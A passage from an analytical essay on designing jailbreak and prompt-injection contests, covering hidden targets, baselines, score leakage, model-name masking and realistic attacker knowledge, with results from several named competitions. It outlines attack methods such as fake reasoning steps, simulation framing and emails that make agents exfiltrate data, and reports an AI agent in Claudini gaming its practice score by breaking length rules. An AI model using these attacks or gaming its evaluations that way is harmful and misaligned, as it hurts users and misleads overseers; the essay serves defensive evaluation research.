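The finalists showed no obvious overfitting, averaging about 81% on the two disclosed models together and 82% on the secret one. But the organisers picked these ten teams partly by their scores on the secret model, so a team that had overfitted badly would have been less likely to appear in the table. This may have happened to the team rush_rush, which stood sixth on the public leaderboard, with 64% on Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna, but did not make the final ten. If the organisers scored the same submission and did not disqualify it, its prompts worked on at most 27 of the 50 behaviours (54%) on the secret model, since 28 would have put it ahead of STAIR.

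In Track 1B, the finalists submitted programs instead of prompts. The organisers ran the programs on 35 behaviours the teams had not seen, and tested the resulting prompts on Llama 2 and two secret models.

| Track 1B team | Llama 2 | Secret model 1 | Secret model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAttack | 91% | 86% | 91% |
| ModelCrackers | 74% | 80% | 74% |
| Safety_LLM_Astar | 71% | 80% | 71% |
| ARedTeam | 66% | 71% | 83% |
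| suibianwanwan | 71% | 63% | 69% |
| ateam | 37% | 51% | 66% |
| Da Best Team | 11% | 60% | 71% |

Da Best Team succeeded on 4 of the 35 behaviours on the disclosed model, and on 21 and 25 on the two secret models. Its average success rate was about 54 percentage points higher on the secret models, so the gap makes no sense as a measure of overfitting to the disclosed one. A likelier explanation is that Llama 2, the disclosed model, was a harder target. In *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) wrote after competing against Llama 2 that it seemed to be among the hardest models to crack, and that papers on attacks often choose easy ones.

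Difficulty can also distort the comparison in the other direction. If the organisers had disclosed an easy model and kept Llama 2 secret, Da Best Team's score would have fallen sharply on the hidden target, and people would have blamed overfitting.

### Subtracting the difficulty

One repair is to run a baseline attack, which nobody tuned to any of the models, alongside the new one. If the baseline also does worse on the hidden models, they are probably harder, and the organisers can subtract its drop:

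excess drop = (new attack's drop) − (baseline's drop)

The organisers in Singapore published no baseline scores for the secret models, so this isn't possible there, but *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) provides enough data to try it. In AutoRISE, an AI coding agent repeatedly rewrites an attack program, tests it on a few practice models, and keeps each change that raises a score based mostly on attack success. This produced two sets of 200 prompts. The agent developed the Standard set on four models with moderate defences, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, and the Frontier set on two with stronger defences, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. Gautam and colleagues then ran both sets on five held-out models. A prompt counted as successful if at least two of three judge models labelled the reply harmful. WildJailbreak, an older public collection of jailbreak prompts, can serve as the baseline.

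| Prompt set | Practice models | Held-out models | Drop | Baseline's drop | Excess drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.5% | 40.0% | 40.5 points | 21.9 points | 18.6 points |
| Frontier | 19.5% | 35.7% | −16.2 points | −19.1 points | 2.9 points |

The correction removes about half of the Standard set's drop. The Frontier set did better on unseen models, but the baseline improved by even more because the practice models were unusually hard, leaving a small excess drop. Gautam and colleagues argue that hard practice models pushed the agent towards attacks that exploit weaknesses common to many models. The small excess drop fits that explanation, but the baseline succeeded so rarely against the two practice models (3.2% on average) that its success rate had almost no room to fall.

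The same problem occurs at the top of the scale. DeepAttack scored 96% and 98% on the disclosed models in Track 1A and 98% on the secret one. An attack that strong would show no drop even if the secret model were considerably harder to attack. A weaker attack would show the difference, so the baseline's drop is a reliable guide only if the baseline is about as strong as the attack under test.

The amount of overfitting depends on how it is calculated. The Standard set kept 50% of its success rate when it moved to the held-out models, and so did the baseline, which fell from 44.2% to 22.3%. Subtracting the success rates shows that the Standard set overfitted by 18.6 points, while dividing them shows no overfitting. Neither method is clearly right, and a contest would have to announce beforehand which one it used.

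Which model looks harder to attack also depends on the baseline method. In *Boosting Jailbreak Transferability for Large Language Models*, DeepAttack's members, Liu, Zhou and Yan (2024), ran two older methods on the disclosed models in Singapore. GCG succeeded on 46% of behaviours on Llama 2 and 24% on Vicuna, which makes Vicuna look harder. I-GCG reversed that order, with 54% on Llama 2 and 80% on Vicuna. Some of GCG's drop on Vicuna may be due to overfitting, if the researchers ran its search on Llama 2. Old public prompts like WildJailbreak avoid that problem, but developers may have trained their newer models to refuse them.

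Finally, the contests were small. With 50 behaviours, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. The correction combines four such rates, so if their errors are independent, its standard error is about 14 points and its 95% interval extends about 28 points either way. With 35 behaviours, the interval extends about 33 points either way. Using the same behaviours throughout cancels some of this error, but the contests also had only one or two hidden models, which may not resemble the models people care about.

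### The dispute at CLAS 2024

The same weakness led to an argument at CLAS 2024, a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Xiang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *CLAS 2024*, describe it as the first competition to cover the safety of both language models and agents. In its jailbreaking track, teams rewrote harmful requests to get past a model's refusals. Xiang (2024) explained to the teams in *ABout track I evaluation* that the organisers ran every prompt on two targets. They disclosed one, Gemma 2B, but hid the other and the model that judged the replies.

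On 25 October 2024, near the end of the test phase, a participant posting as xxxcs (2024), in *Question about Track 1*, objected that results would "highly depend on luck or who can guess the hidden models", and thought that disclosing the target would allow a fairer comparison of algorithms. The organisers replied that they had hidden the target to ensure that attacks transferred, that they had announced this before the development phase, and that it was too late to change. They had hidden the judge to prevent "double jailbreaking", in which a prompt fools the judge as well as the target. The participant had already argued in the opening message that organisers could easily catch such prompts by checking the winners' code and responses.

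The organisers were right that a disclosed target cannot show whether an attack transfers, but the AutoRISE results suggest that the participant was right that luck matters. On the five held-out models, the Standard set succeeded 88%, 65%, 23%, 21% and 3% of the time. It would have scored 88% in a contest with GPT-4.1-mini as the only hidden target, and 3% in one with GPT-5.2. The choice of target could also have decided the winner. The Standard set beat the Frontier set on two of the five models and lost on the other three, despite its higher average.

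A hidden model can still be a weak test if the agent practised on a close relative. The 88% was for GPT-4.1-mini, and the agent's practice models included GPT-4.1. Without GPT-4.1-mini, the Standard set's average on held-out models falls from 40% to 28%.

Guessing the hidden target would help in the same way, because a team could practise on the model itself or a close relative. The track's winners, Yang and Fu (2024), report in *Transferable Ensemble Black-box Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models* that they practised on Gemma 2B and a newer Gemma model. They ran two existing attack methods on every request and kept whichever prompt scored higher. They considered choosing partly at random to avoid over-optimising for their own set-up, but dropped the idea because always keeping the higher-scoring prompt did better in their own tests. Those tests were a poor basis for the decision, because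 a local test is biased towards the prompts that score highest locally.

Using several hidden models from different developers would answer most of the complaint, because correctly guessing one of them would help an attacker less. Gautam and colleagues put the cost of testing their prompts on one more model at $1 to $3, so there is little reason to test finished prompts on only one hidden target. The models need replacing, however. The JBDistill prompts that averaged 81.8% on Zhang and colleagues' held-out models reached only 23.0% on the newer models that Gautam and colleagues used.

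### Holding back requests instead of models

Some evaluations disclose the target but hold back the harmful requests. The red-teaming track of the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, another NeurIPS competition, did this. When the test phase opened, Mazeika (2023), in *TDC 2023 Update*, told the red-teaming teams that the behaviours were new but the models were the same. The track can be mistaken for a hidden-target design because its entry page, CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023), refers to a "dev phase LLM" and a "test phase LLM". Only the separate trojan track, in which teams looked for hidden triggers planted in a model, got new models. The red-teaming results therefore show whether methods worked on new requests, but not whether they would have worked on models other than Llama 2.

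New requests can still be a severe test. In Singapore, the team hacktech succeeded on 62% of the Track 1A behaviours on Llama 2, but on only 6% of the unseen Track 1B behaviours on the same model. Limits on computing power may explain part of the drop. Liu and colleagues write that these limits made them cut their search from 1,000 steps to 100. They recovered much of the loss by starting each search from strings that had worked in Track 1A, which raised their score on Llama 2 from 66% to 91%.

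*Claudini* relied heavily on requests and texts that the attacker had not seen, which it calls "held-out targets", although most of them are not models. In one experiment, an AI agent designed search algorithms to fool GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that screens messages for harmful content. The agent practised on a single harmful request, and the researchers scored its algorithms on 40 others. I-GCG, the strongest existing method, reached a loss of 0.02 during practice, but its loss on the new requests was 0.91 and it succeeded on 48% of them. The agent's best algorithm had a higher loss during practice, 0.13, but its loss on the new requests was only 0.23 and it succeeded on 80% of them.

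Testing on unseen requests also exposed the agent's cheating. After about 95 versions in one run, it stopped improving its algorithm and began gaming the practice score. It made the attack string longer than the rules allowed, tried many random starting points, and began new searches from its previous best answer. The practice loss fell sharply, but these tricks did not work on the unseen requests.

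Another agent, whose task was to force a model to output a random string, found that it could put the wanted string in the input. This shortcut worked just as well on new strings, where it had the lowest loss of any agent's algorithm on that task. It did poorly only when the researchers moved to a different model and a different task. New test cases from the same source can share a loophole with the old ones, which is an argument for changing the model as well as the requests.

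In *Claudini*, agents developed attack algorithms on three unrelated models, then ran them against MetaSecAlign, one of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues had attacked. The best algorithm succeeded on all 50 test instructions against the 70-billion-parameter version, compared with 82% for the best existing method after tuning. But the algorithms needed MetaSecAlign's weights to run, so they tailored each attack string to the target. *Claudini* therefore tested whether the algorithms would work on a new model, but not whether attack strings made for one model would work on another.

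That distinction answers a serious objection to hidden targets. Andriushchenko and colleagues broke every model in their main comparison by adapting the attack to each one. Those attacks would have scored lower in a contest like Track 1A, where a single prompt has to work on several models, even though a real attacker would readily tailor a prompt to one victim. Organisers who care about methods can hide the target while teams are developing their algorithms, then give the finished algorithms full access to it. This would reward algorithms that adapt well to the target, while those that merely memorised their practice models would still fail.

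### How repeated scoring leaks a hidden target

A hidden target becomes less useful each time attackers see a score on it. The simplest reason is that some scores are high by chance. Suppose a team has many versions of an attack, each with a true success rate of 50%, and scores each version on a separate sample of 50 requests. The best of five will score about 58% on average, and the best of a hundred about 68%. A team that reports its best score will therefore seem to have improved its attack just by testing more versions.

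Results for individual requests reveal far more than a total score does. If a team submits five versions of an attack and each independently works on half the requests, about 97% of the requests (1 − 0.5⁵) will have at least one version that works. A team that knew which version worked on each request could combine them into a nearly perfect set of prompts without learning anything about attacks in general. Reporting only a total score for each submission prevents this, unless the team can submit often enough to change one prompt at a time and see whether the total changes.

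That is why organisers limit both the number of submissions and the detail they return. The Trojan Detection Challenge allowed five submissions a day during its 14-week development phase, nearly 500 per team, but only five in total in the test phase. Mazeika told teams that each of these submissions would return a score without the model's replies. At CLAS, Avinaash Anand K. (2024) asked in *Evaluation Pipeline for Jailbreaking Track in Testing Phase* for results on each prompt so that teams could modify their approaches. The organisers wanted methods to generalise, so they refused and offered one total per model.

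Teams still learned from their total scores. Avinaash Anand K. noticed that his team's scores on Gemma 2B were almost exactly 0.16 times the part measuring how closely a prompt's wording matched the original request. The jailbreak part was therefore zero, and he suspected that the organisers' software was miscounting the length of the prompts. Another team changed its attack after seeing its scores, because it thought the hidden judge was biased. On 26 October, Xiang (2024) announced a new scoring formula in *About Track I Evaluation* and gave every team two more submissions to compensate. This was fair to the teams, but it also gave them two more chances to learn about the hidden target.

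The Singapore organisers kept scores on the secret models off the public leaderboard and let each team nominate up to two submissions for the final ranking. This leaks almost nothing about the secret models, but it also prevents teams from spotting an error like the one Avinaash Anand K. suspected. Organisers could avoid this problem by hiding two models, reporting scores on one throughout the contest and saving the other for a single run at the end.

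## The case for masking names when models are compared

Suppose the lab mainly wants to know whether its chat model is harder to attack than its rivals' models. It enters a public contest where participants can attack any of six models. If the names are visible, some people will attack the most famous model because breaking it would impress others. Some will choose the model with the largest prize, and a few will pick a company they dislike. The success rates will then reflect this attention as well as the models' robustness. Organisers mask names so that reputation doesn't influence these choices, much as a clinical trial hides who got the placebo so that patients' and doctors' expectations don't affect the result.

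### How attention distorts a ranking

The number of successful attacks grows with the number of attempts. Dividing by attempts corrects for that, but not for differences in who made them. Suppose a lab's model is famous and a rival's is obscure. Experts succeed in 10% of chats with the lab's model and 20% with the rival's, while novices succeed in 1% and 2%, so the lab's model is twice as hard to attack for both groups. But most experts choose the lab's model because they want credit for breaking it, and most novices choose the rival's because they expect to fail against the famous one. Attacks on the lab's model can then have a higher success rate overall.

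| Design | Attackers | Successes, lab's model | Successes, rival's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names shown, free choice | Experts | 80 of 800 | 40 of 200 |
| | Novices | 2 of 200 | 16 of 800 |
| | All | 82 of 1,000 (8.2%) | 56 of 1,000 (5.6%) |
| Names masked, random assignment | Experts | 50 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
| | Novices | 5 of 500 | 10 of 500 |
| | All | 55 of 1,000 (5.5%) | 110 of 1,000 (11.0%) |

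When names are shown, the better model looks worse, even though each model gets 1,000 chats, because the two models face different mixes of experts and novices. Random assignment gives both models the same mix, which corrects the ranking. Masking also helps, because an expert assigned to the obscure model won't lose interest on seeing its name. If attackers pick their own targets, masking stops them from choosing by reputation, but they can still choose by how a model responds.

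### Random aliases in the Arena

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena masked model names but did not assign participants a target. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agents used tools such as email, wrote code, or operated a computer through screenshots. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. Dziemian and colleagues report 8,648 successes in about 272,000 chats, with success rates per chat ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers asked developers to switch off extra filters, so the ranking compares models rather than finished products.

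The website listed each participant's random aliases alphabetically and selected the first model by default. People often stick with a default. If the organisers had listed the models alphabetically by their real names, everyone would have started on Claude Haiku 4.5. With random aliases, each model was the default for roughly one participant in 13, or about 36 people.

Giving each person different aliases also limits gossip. If everyone knows a model as "Capella", a forum post saying that Capella is easy gives the model a new reputation under that alias. This could have happened in an earlier contest by the same company, the Agent Red Teaming challenge of March and April 2025. Gray Swan's (2025) published results list one star name per model, including Capella for Llama 3.3 70B, which suggests that all participants saw the same names.

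### Whether attackers spread their effort evenly

Dziemian and colleagues argue that the Arena's ranking reflects the models rather than the attention they received. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and models with more attackers did not clearly have higher attack success rates. The ranking also stayed largely stable throughout the contest.

The number of attackers is weak evidence, though, because it doesn't measure their skill or persistence. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that participants varied in experience and could switch freely between models, and that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. The largest group of near-identical attacks, all 63 of them from one person, presented the agent's task as a simulation with a control panel. That template worked on nine models, so the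 attack success rate against a model could depend on whether that person happened to try the template on it.

Claude Opus 4.5's 0.5% amounts to about 60 successes in 12,000 chats, and one skilled attacker might have added noticeably to that. Small gaps in the ranking, such as 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 against 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, therefore deserve little weight. The 17-fold gap between 0.5% and 8.5% is unlikely to be an accident, because attackers who didn't know which model was which would have had to split very unevenly by skill to produce it.

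Masking also can't correct for differences in the tests. Three of the Arena's models could not process images, so they skipped the scenarios that involved operating a computer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst in those scenarios, where attacks succeeded 16.2% of the time, compared with 8.9% when it used tools. It would still have come last without them, but by much less. Most models ran with their step-by-step reasoning mode off, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and two others kept theirs on.

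In the 2025 challenge, participants spread their effort unevenly across models even though the names were masked. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and that over 62,000 succeeded. Gray Swan's figures, excluding two models that joined late, range from about 57,000 to 119,000 chats per model. The three models with the lowest success rates averaged about 109,000 chats each, compared with about 66,000 for the three with the highest.

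The prizes may explain this. Gray Swan ranked participants by "unique breaks", and the top five all finished with 924, which is 21 times the number of scenarios. That suggests participants earned credit only once for each scenario on each model. If so, someone who had broken an easy model in every scenario would have had nothing more to gain from attacking it, and would have moved on to harder ones.

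A ranking by number of successes would have been badly wrong as a result. Attackers succeeded 3,380 times against Llama 3.1 405B and 3,160 times against a model known only as Spica, which makes the two look about equally robust. But Spica faced nearly twice as many chats, and attackers' success rate against it was 2.99%, compared with 5.89% for Llama. Attackers had by far the fewest successes against OpenAI's o3, at 349, but its rate of 2.50% put it sixth. Even that comparison is doubtful, because Zou and colleagues warn that o3's late entry may have inflated its rate. By then, participants had spent weeks learning which attacks worked on the other models.

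### Masking to persuade labs to take part

Besides making comparisons fairer, masking names may also make developers more willing to take part. AI Village, a group of security and machine-learning specialists, helped run a public red-teaming event at the hacker convention DEF CON in 2023. According to its *Generative Red Team Recap*, the developers lost interest after ChatGPT's release, when people were publicising its failures and the industry felt under attack. They came back after a successful trial event and support from the White House. The last two requirements in the negotiations were anonymity for the models and a six-month delay before disclosure.

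The generative AI red-team challenge at DEF CON 31 drew 2,244 people, who each had 50 minutes. According to Crouse (2023), in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*, each of them attacked a model chosen at random from a set built by eight developers. Masking combined with random assignment is a good basis for a ranking, but the organisers studied the models as a group instead. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces their explanation that the data were hard to analyse because the outputs carried no developer labels and the systems were not equivalent. Some developers had supplied research models with little safety training and others had supplied models with additional safety layers, so a ranking would have mixed the two kinds.

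Conversations at the same event were spread unevenly across 21 challenges. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* explains that participants could attempt any of the challenges, which appeared in random order. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 2,350 conversations for the most popular challenge, extracting a hidden credit card number, and 191 for the least popular, catching a model overcorrecting in its answers about a minority group. Some challenges probably took more conversations to complete than others, but a 12-fold range suggests that preference played a large part. People choosing among famous and obscure models might be just as selective.

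Labs have another reason to want masking when a model is unreleased. Zou and colleagues report that several models in the 2025 challenge were not yet public. At the labs' request, seven of the 22 models were still anonymous when Gray Swan published the results. Anonymity probably brought in models that labs would otherwise have kept out, but a company deciding which model to buy can't do much with a ninth-place result for a model identified only as Spica.

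DEF CON's 2024 event did not compare models, and the organisers named the target as OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A separate model called WildGuard screened for harmful content. In *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32*, AI Village promised participants a model card, a document describing what the model was for and how it should behave. Participants had to show that OLMo fell short of that description. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *To Err is AI* that nobody can show that a system violates its intended behaviour unless the intent is public.

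In an account published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the winner of the prize for best single submission describes studying OLMo's model card for gaps and noticing that it didn't address legal advice. OLMo would summarise laws that did not exist, and a warning was added to the card. A participant attacking an unnamed "Model C" would not have had that card. When WildGuard detected a problem, however, it prompted OLMo again with instructions to refuse, which is less secure than a guaranteed refusal. McGregor and colleagues write that the organisers didn't show participants this, although it might have helped them.

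### What attackers lose without the name

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation helped analyse the Arena's data. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* presents such contests as a way to inform users about the risks of different models, but also says that real attackers tailor their techniques to particular targets. Masking makes tailoring harder because attackers can't look up what others have published about the model, so the ranking may hold only for attackers who don't know their target.

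Suppose attackers who don't know which model they are attacking succeed in 3% of chats with a lab's model and 5% with a rival's. Someone has published a weakness in the lab's earlier models that the new one shares, so attackers who know the names succeed in 12% of chats with the lab's model and 6% with the rival's. Both rankings are correct for the attackers who produced them. A bank that has announced which model it uses should care about the second, because its attackers will also know the name.

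Dziemian and colleagues found some signs that models differ in ways an informed attacker could exploit. Planting fake reasoning steps was among the most effective strategies against Claude, GPT and open-weight models (those anyone can download), but other strategies worked unusually well on the open-weight models without ranking highly overall. The researchers suggest that model families may have their own weak points. Fake reasoning also has to match the target's format, which varies between models. An attacker who knows the model's name may be able to find the format in the developer's documentation instead of guessing.

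Tailoring attacks to the model also helped in the LLMail-Inject contest. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports that the second-placed team climbed the rankings with strategies suited to how attention worked in each of the two models. Attackers who don't know the model's name can learn some of this by trial and error if they have enough queries, so masking probably hinders them less in a month-long contest than in a 50-minute session. It will still favour models whose weaknesses are widely known, because their attackers lose the most information.

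Organisers can make up for part of the loss by disclosing other information. In another contest with eight masked models, Gray Swan showed competitors the system prompts, the models' reasoning and the judges' criteria. An attack had to work in several test cases to pass, and about 7% of submissions succeeded.

### Showing names and assigning targets

Organisers could instead assign models at random and tell attackers which one they have. In the invented contest between the lab and its obscure rival, this would produce the same correct ranking as masking, provided that attackers tried equally hard after learning the name and that published knowledge helped equally against both models. If published knowledge helped more against one of them, the ranking would reflect that, as it should if real attackers will know the name too. The difficulty is that an expert assigned the obscure model may try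 less hard, giving up early or saving a promising new attack for a more prestigious target.

A quota would help with this. Each attacker might have to hold 100 chats with every model, in random order, so that the organisers could compare each person's results across models. Differences in skill would largely cancel out. But attackers could still use up their quota on half-hearted attempts, and a strict limit would cut off the persistent attackers who are most likely to find rare failures.

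Evaluators can also let people choose which model to attack and correct for their choices afterwards. In the invented contest with names shown, comparing experts only with experts gives 10% for the lab's model and 20% for the rival's, and comparing novices only with novices gives 1% and 2%. Both comparisons put the models in the right order, whereas combining experts and novices put them in the wrong one. This method needs enough people of similar skill to attack both models, and it doesn't correct for someone trying harder on one than on the other.

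None of these designs shows how much difference the name makes. To find out, organisers could assign models at random and then show the real names to a random half of the attackers. If the success rate against a model were much higher in the informed half, its masked score would understate its vulnerability to attackers who know its name. The Arena would be a natural place to try this. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) announced plans for quarterly updates with new scenarios and the latest models. Because the scenarios will change, the two halves would have to be compared within a single round.

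## The case for giving attackers what real attackers would know

Telling half the attackers the target models' names would show how much a name helps them, but not whether real attackers would know it. On the fourth view, the design should depend on what real attackers know. A lab learns little from attacks that nobody outside the test could carry out, or from failures that a real attacker could easily have avoided.

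The lab's two targets face very different attackers in the real world. Someone who wants the chat model to write a phishing email signs up for the product by name, looks up other people's jailbreaks, and rewrites the request until the model complies, using each reply to improve the next attempt. Someone who plants instructions in an email may not know whether the recipient uses an AI agent, let alone which one, and never sees the agent's reply. If nothing happens, the attacker can't tell whether a spam filter caught the email, the agent ignored it, or the user never asked the agent about it.

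A realistic test of the chat model would therefore name the model and allow plenty of queries, while one of the email agent would allow few or none. The email test wouldn't necessarily hide the agent's name, because an attacker might guess which product a company uses. They could then buy a subscription and practise on their own inbox as much as they could afford, though without the victim's messages and settings, before sending the victim one polished email.

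### Microsoft's email contest

Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest is a large public test of the second kind of attack. Abdelnabi and colleagues report that 839 participants made 461,640 submissions in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. In each challenge, a simulated user made a fixed request to the assistant, such as asking it to summarise recent emails. The attacker's email had to make the assistant send a message to a particular address. At the hardest of the four levels, that message also had to contain a profit forecast from another email in the inbox.

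Attackers saw only which stages of an attack had worked, not the assistant's output. But they knew which model they were attacking, because each challenge's label named the defence and the model, either Phi-3 or GPT-4o-mini.

Attackers submitted about 371,000 emails in the first phase. The assistant retrieved 362,000 of them, and 180,000 of those escaped detection. The assistant tried to send a message in response to 7,200 of the undetected emails, and got both the address and the content right for about 3,000, or 0.8% of all submissions. The detectors flagged another 21,400 emails that would otherwise have succeeded, so without them there would have been about eight times as many successes. Attackers also faced a trade-off, because the assistant tried to send a message in response to 19% of the flagged emails but only 4% of the ones that escaped detection.

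The contest gave attackers more attempts and more feedback than they would probably get against a real inbox. Teams that eventually beat a challenge made an average of 89 failed submissions before their first success when the defence was a text classifier, and 506 when it was a language model that judged each email. A real attacker who sent one person 506 strange emails would probably attract attention, and would also lack most of the feedback. An attacker who controls the destination address can see a stolen forecast arrive, but can't tell whether a failed email got past the filter.

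A better estimate for an attacker with one chance would be how often a team's first email in a challenge succeeded. Anyone could calculate this from the published data, which include the team and time of each submission. Even that figure would be too high for some real attackers, because teams used what they had learned from other challenges.

Abdelnabi and colleagues say they told attackers how the defences worked partly because real attackers could read the same public papers, and partly to test motivated, knowledgeable attackers. Their contest is therefore a compromise between realism and the worst case, which makes failed attacks hard to interpret. In the second phase, nobody beat GPT-4o-mini when all the defences were combined. The combination may be strong, or an attacker who could see the assistant's output might have found a way through. The Arena was closer to the worst case. Its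 attackers knew more than is usual, and Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating its success rates as real-world attack frequencies.

### What real attackers seem to do

An attacker with a model's weights can compute gradients to find the most damaging change to an input. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for adversarial examples outside the laboratory. They searched a database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

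They then examined web pages that a commercial phishing detector had classified with low confidence in July 2022. The detector used image classifiers to recognise company logos and login forms. The researchers went through about 4,600 pages to find 100 that might have been adversarial examples. On these, attackers had blurred, cropped or stretched logos, altered company names, or left the names out. Phishers have used tricks like these against text-recognition software for decades, and none requires knowledge of the detector's weights.

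This evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain how an attacker made a given page. They also looked only at pages the detector was unsure about. A very good adversarial example would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, so it would not have been in the sample.

Still, attackers have good reasons to prefer simple tricks. Apruzzese and colleagues describe many deployed systems as "invisible", because outsiders can't tell whether or when a model has acted on something they did. Facebook's spam defences, for example, had four layers, which checked in turn for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, unusual activity and, finally, prohibited content. A blocked spammer usually didn't learn which layer was responsible, and the first layer was there to stop the rapid queries that many published attacks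 need. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, likewise complain that most research examines a neural network without the system around it.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that real intruders have neither a network intrusion detector's weights nor a way to query it. It also repeats an earlier finding that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade such a detector.

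The most relevant evidence for language models comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026). The study searched 1.2 billion web addresses and results from two internet-scanning services, and confirmed about 15,400 planted instructions. 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. Few seem to have been written for a particular model. About half were in HTTP headers, which a website sends with a page but browsers don't display. Most of these headers had generic labels such as "X-AI" or "X-LLM", and labels naming ChatGPT or OpenAI were rare.

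The instructions didn't work well either. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models that read the page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the models received the page with its structure intact.

These figures describe only part of the threat. Many of the instructions came from website owners who wanted to protect their text or expose bots, and only 13 were attempts to steal information. Khodayari and colleagues also found candidates by searching for known phrases, mostly variations on telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions. That method favours crude injections and would miss a message that reads like an ordinary note from a colleague, as some of the successful LLMail-Inject emails did. A test based on the search results might therefore copy the attackers who are easiest to find.

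People who misuse chat models directly know which model they are using. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026), Google's researchers found malware that contacted the company's Gemini model while running and asked it to write code for specific tasks. Whoever built that malware knew which model it would use and could query it beforehand. A chat-model test that hid the model's name would give its attackers less information than these criminals had.

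Attackers' habits can also change quickly. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that criminals had begun to use AI-enabled malware in active operations, and the May 2026 edition described their use of generative models as "industrial-scale". These reports are mainly about attacks that use AI, not attacks on it. But if real attackers avoided sophisticated methods in 2022 because those methods took too much expertise, there is less reason to expect them to keep doing so when AI supplies that expertise.

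Time and skill matter as much as knowledge. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which participants altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors. Four teams beat every detector with every page:

| Place | Queries | What the attack took |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Two people, finishing on day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | Not described |
| 3rd | 608 | One person, finishing on day 12 |
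| 4th | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human effort |

The contest rewarded teams for using few queries, so the winners spent weeks reducing the number they needed. A criminal might do the same under a strict query limit, but would have no reason to if queries were unlimited. If testers had realistic knowledge but an unrealistic deadline, their success rate would still be unrealistic.

### What companies let outsiders do

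A realistic threat model also includes what the target exposes. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. Of these, 32.8% said that outsiders could query their model and see its outputs, 7.4% said outsiders could submit inputs but not see the results, and 25.1% said outsiders had no access to the model, its training data, its inputs or its outputs. Only 4.1% gave outsiders the access needed for a white-box attack that alters inputs, while 34.6% gave them enough for attacks that don't require access to the model itself.

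Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries outsiders could make with the number that 11 published black-box attacks needed.

| Queries | Practitioners who allowed this many | Attacks that needed this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
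| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Researchers had concentrated on a range of query limits that companies rarely offered. Their attacks were still relevant, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows a million. But most of the companies that answered allowed either very few queries or unlimited queries, so a test that gives every attacker 500 queries would represent hardly any of them.

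The survey ended in July 2023, and Grosse and colleagues didn't send it to people who worked only with services like ChatGPT, so its results apply more to companies' own classifiers than to chat models and agents. It also relies on what practitioners believe outsiders can do, and practitioners may underestimate them.

### Why a realistic test can still understate the risk

Even if the organisers copy real conditions exactly, their attackers may do badly because nobody has developed good attacks for those conditions. *SoK*, a systematisation of knowledge by Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), sorted 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers by their assumptions about whether the attacker could query the target, how much detail the target returned, and how much relevant data the attacker had to begin with.

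The published attacks clustered in a few settings. Commercial classifiers often return confidence scores for only their most likely labels, but Suya and colleagues found just one attack designed for that case. They built a better one by adapting a method that normally uses the scores for every label. With up to 100,000 queries, their attack clearly beat the existing one, but it usually did worse than an attack that ignored the scores and used only the top label.

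They found no attacks for someone with plenty of data that only loosely resembles the target's training data. They consider this perhaps the most relevant case in practice, because anyone can collect images from the internet but few people can get a company's private training set.

Organisers who run off-the-shelf attacks under realistic restrictions are therefore partly measuring the state of attack research. The same could happen with the lab's email agent. If its testers have spent years on jailbreaks with instant replies, a week may be too short for them to get good at attacking by email without replies.

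### Whether obscurity protects a deployed model

If real attackers often lack information, a company might want to keep it from them. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured how much this could help, using nine attacks and 181 image classifiers. The only secret they considered was whether the target is defended, meaning built or trained to resist altered images. The attacker can't query the target, so they develop the attack on a surrogate model, which can also be defended or undefended. On average, attacks worked best when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended.

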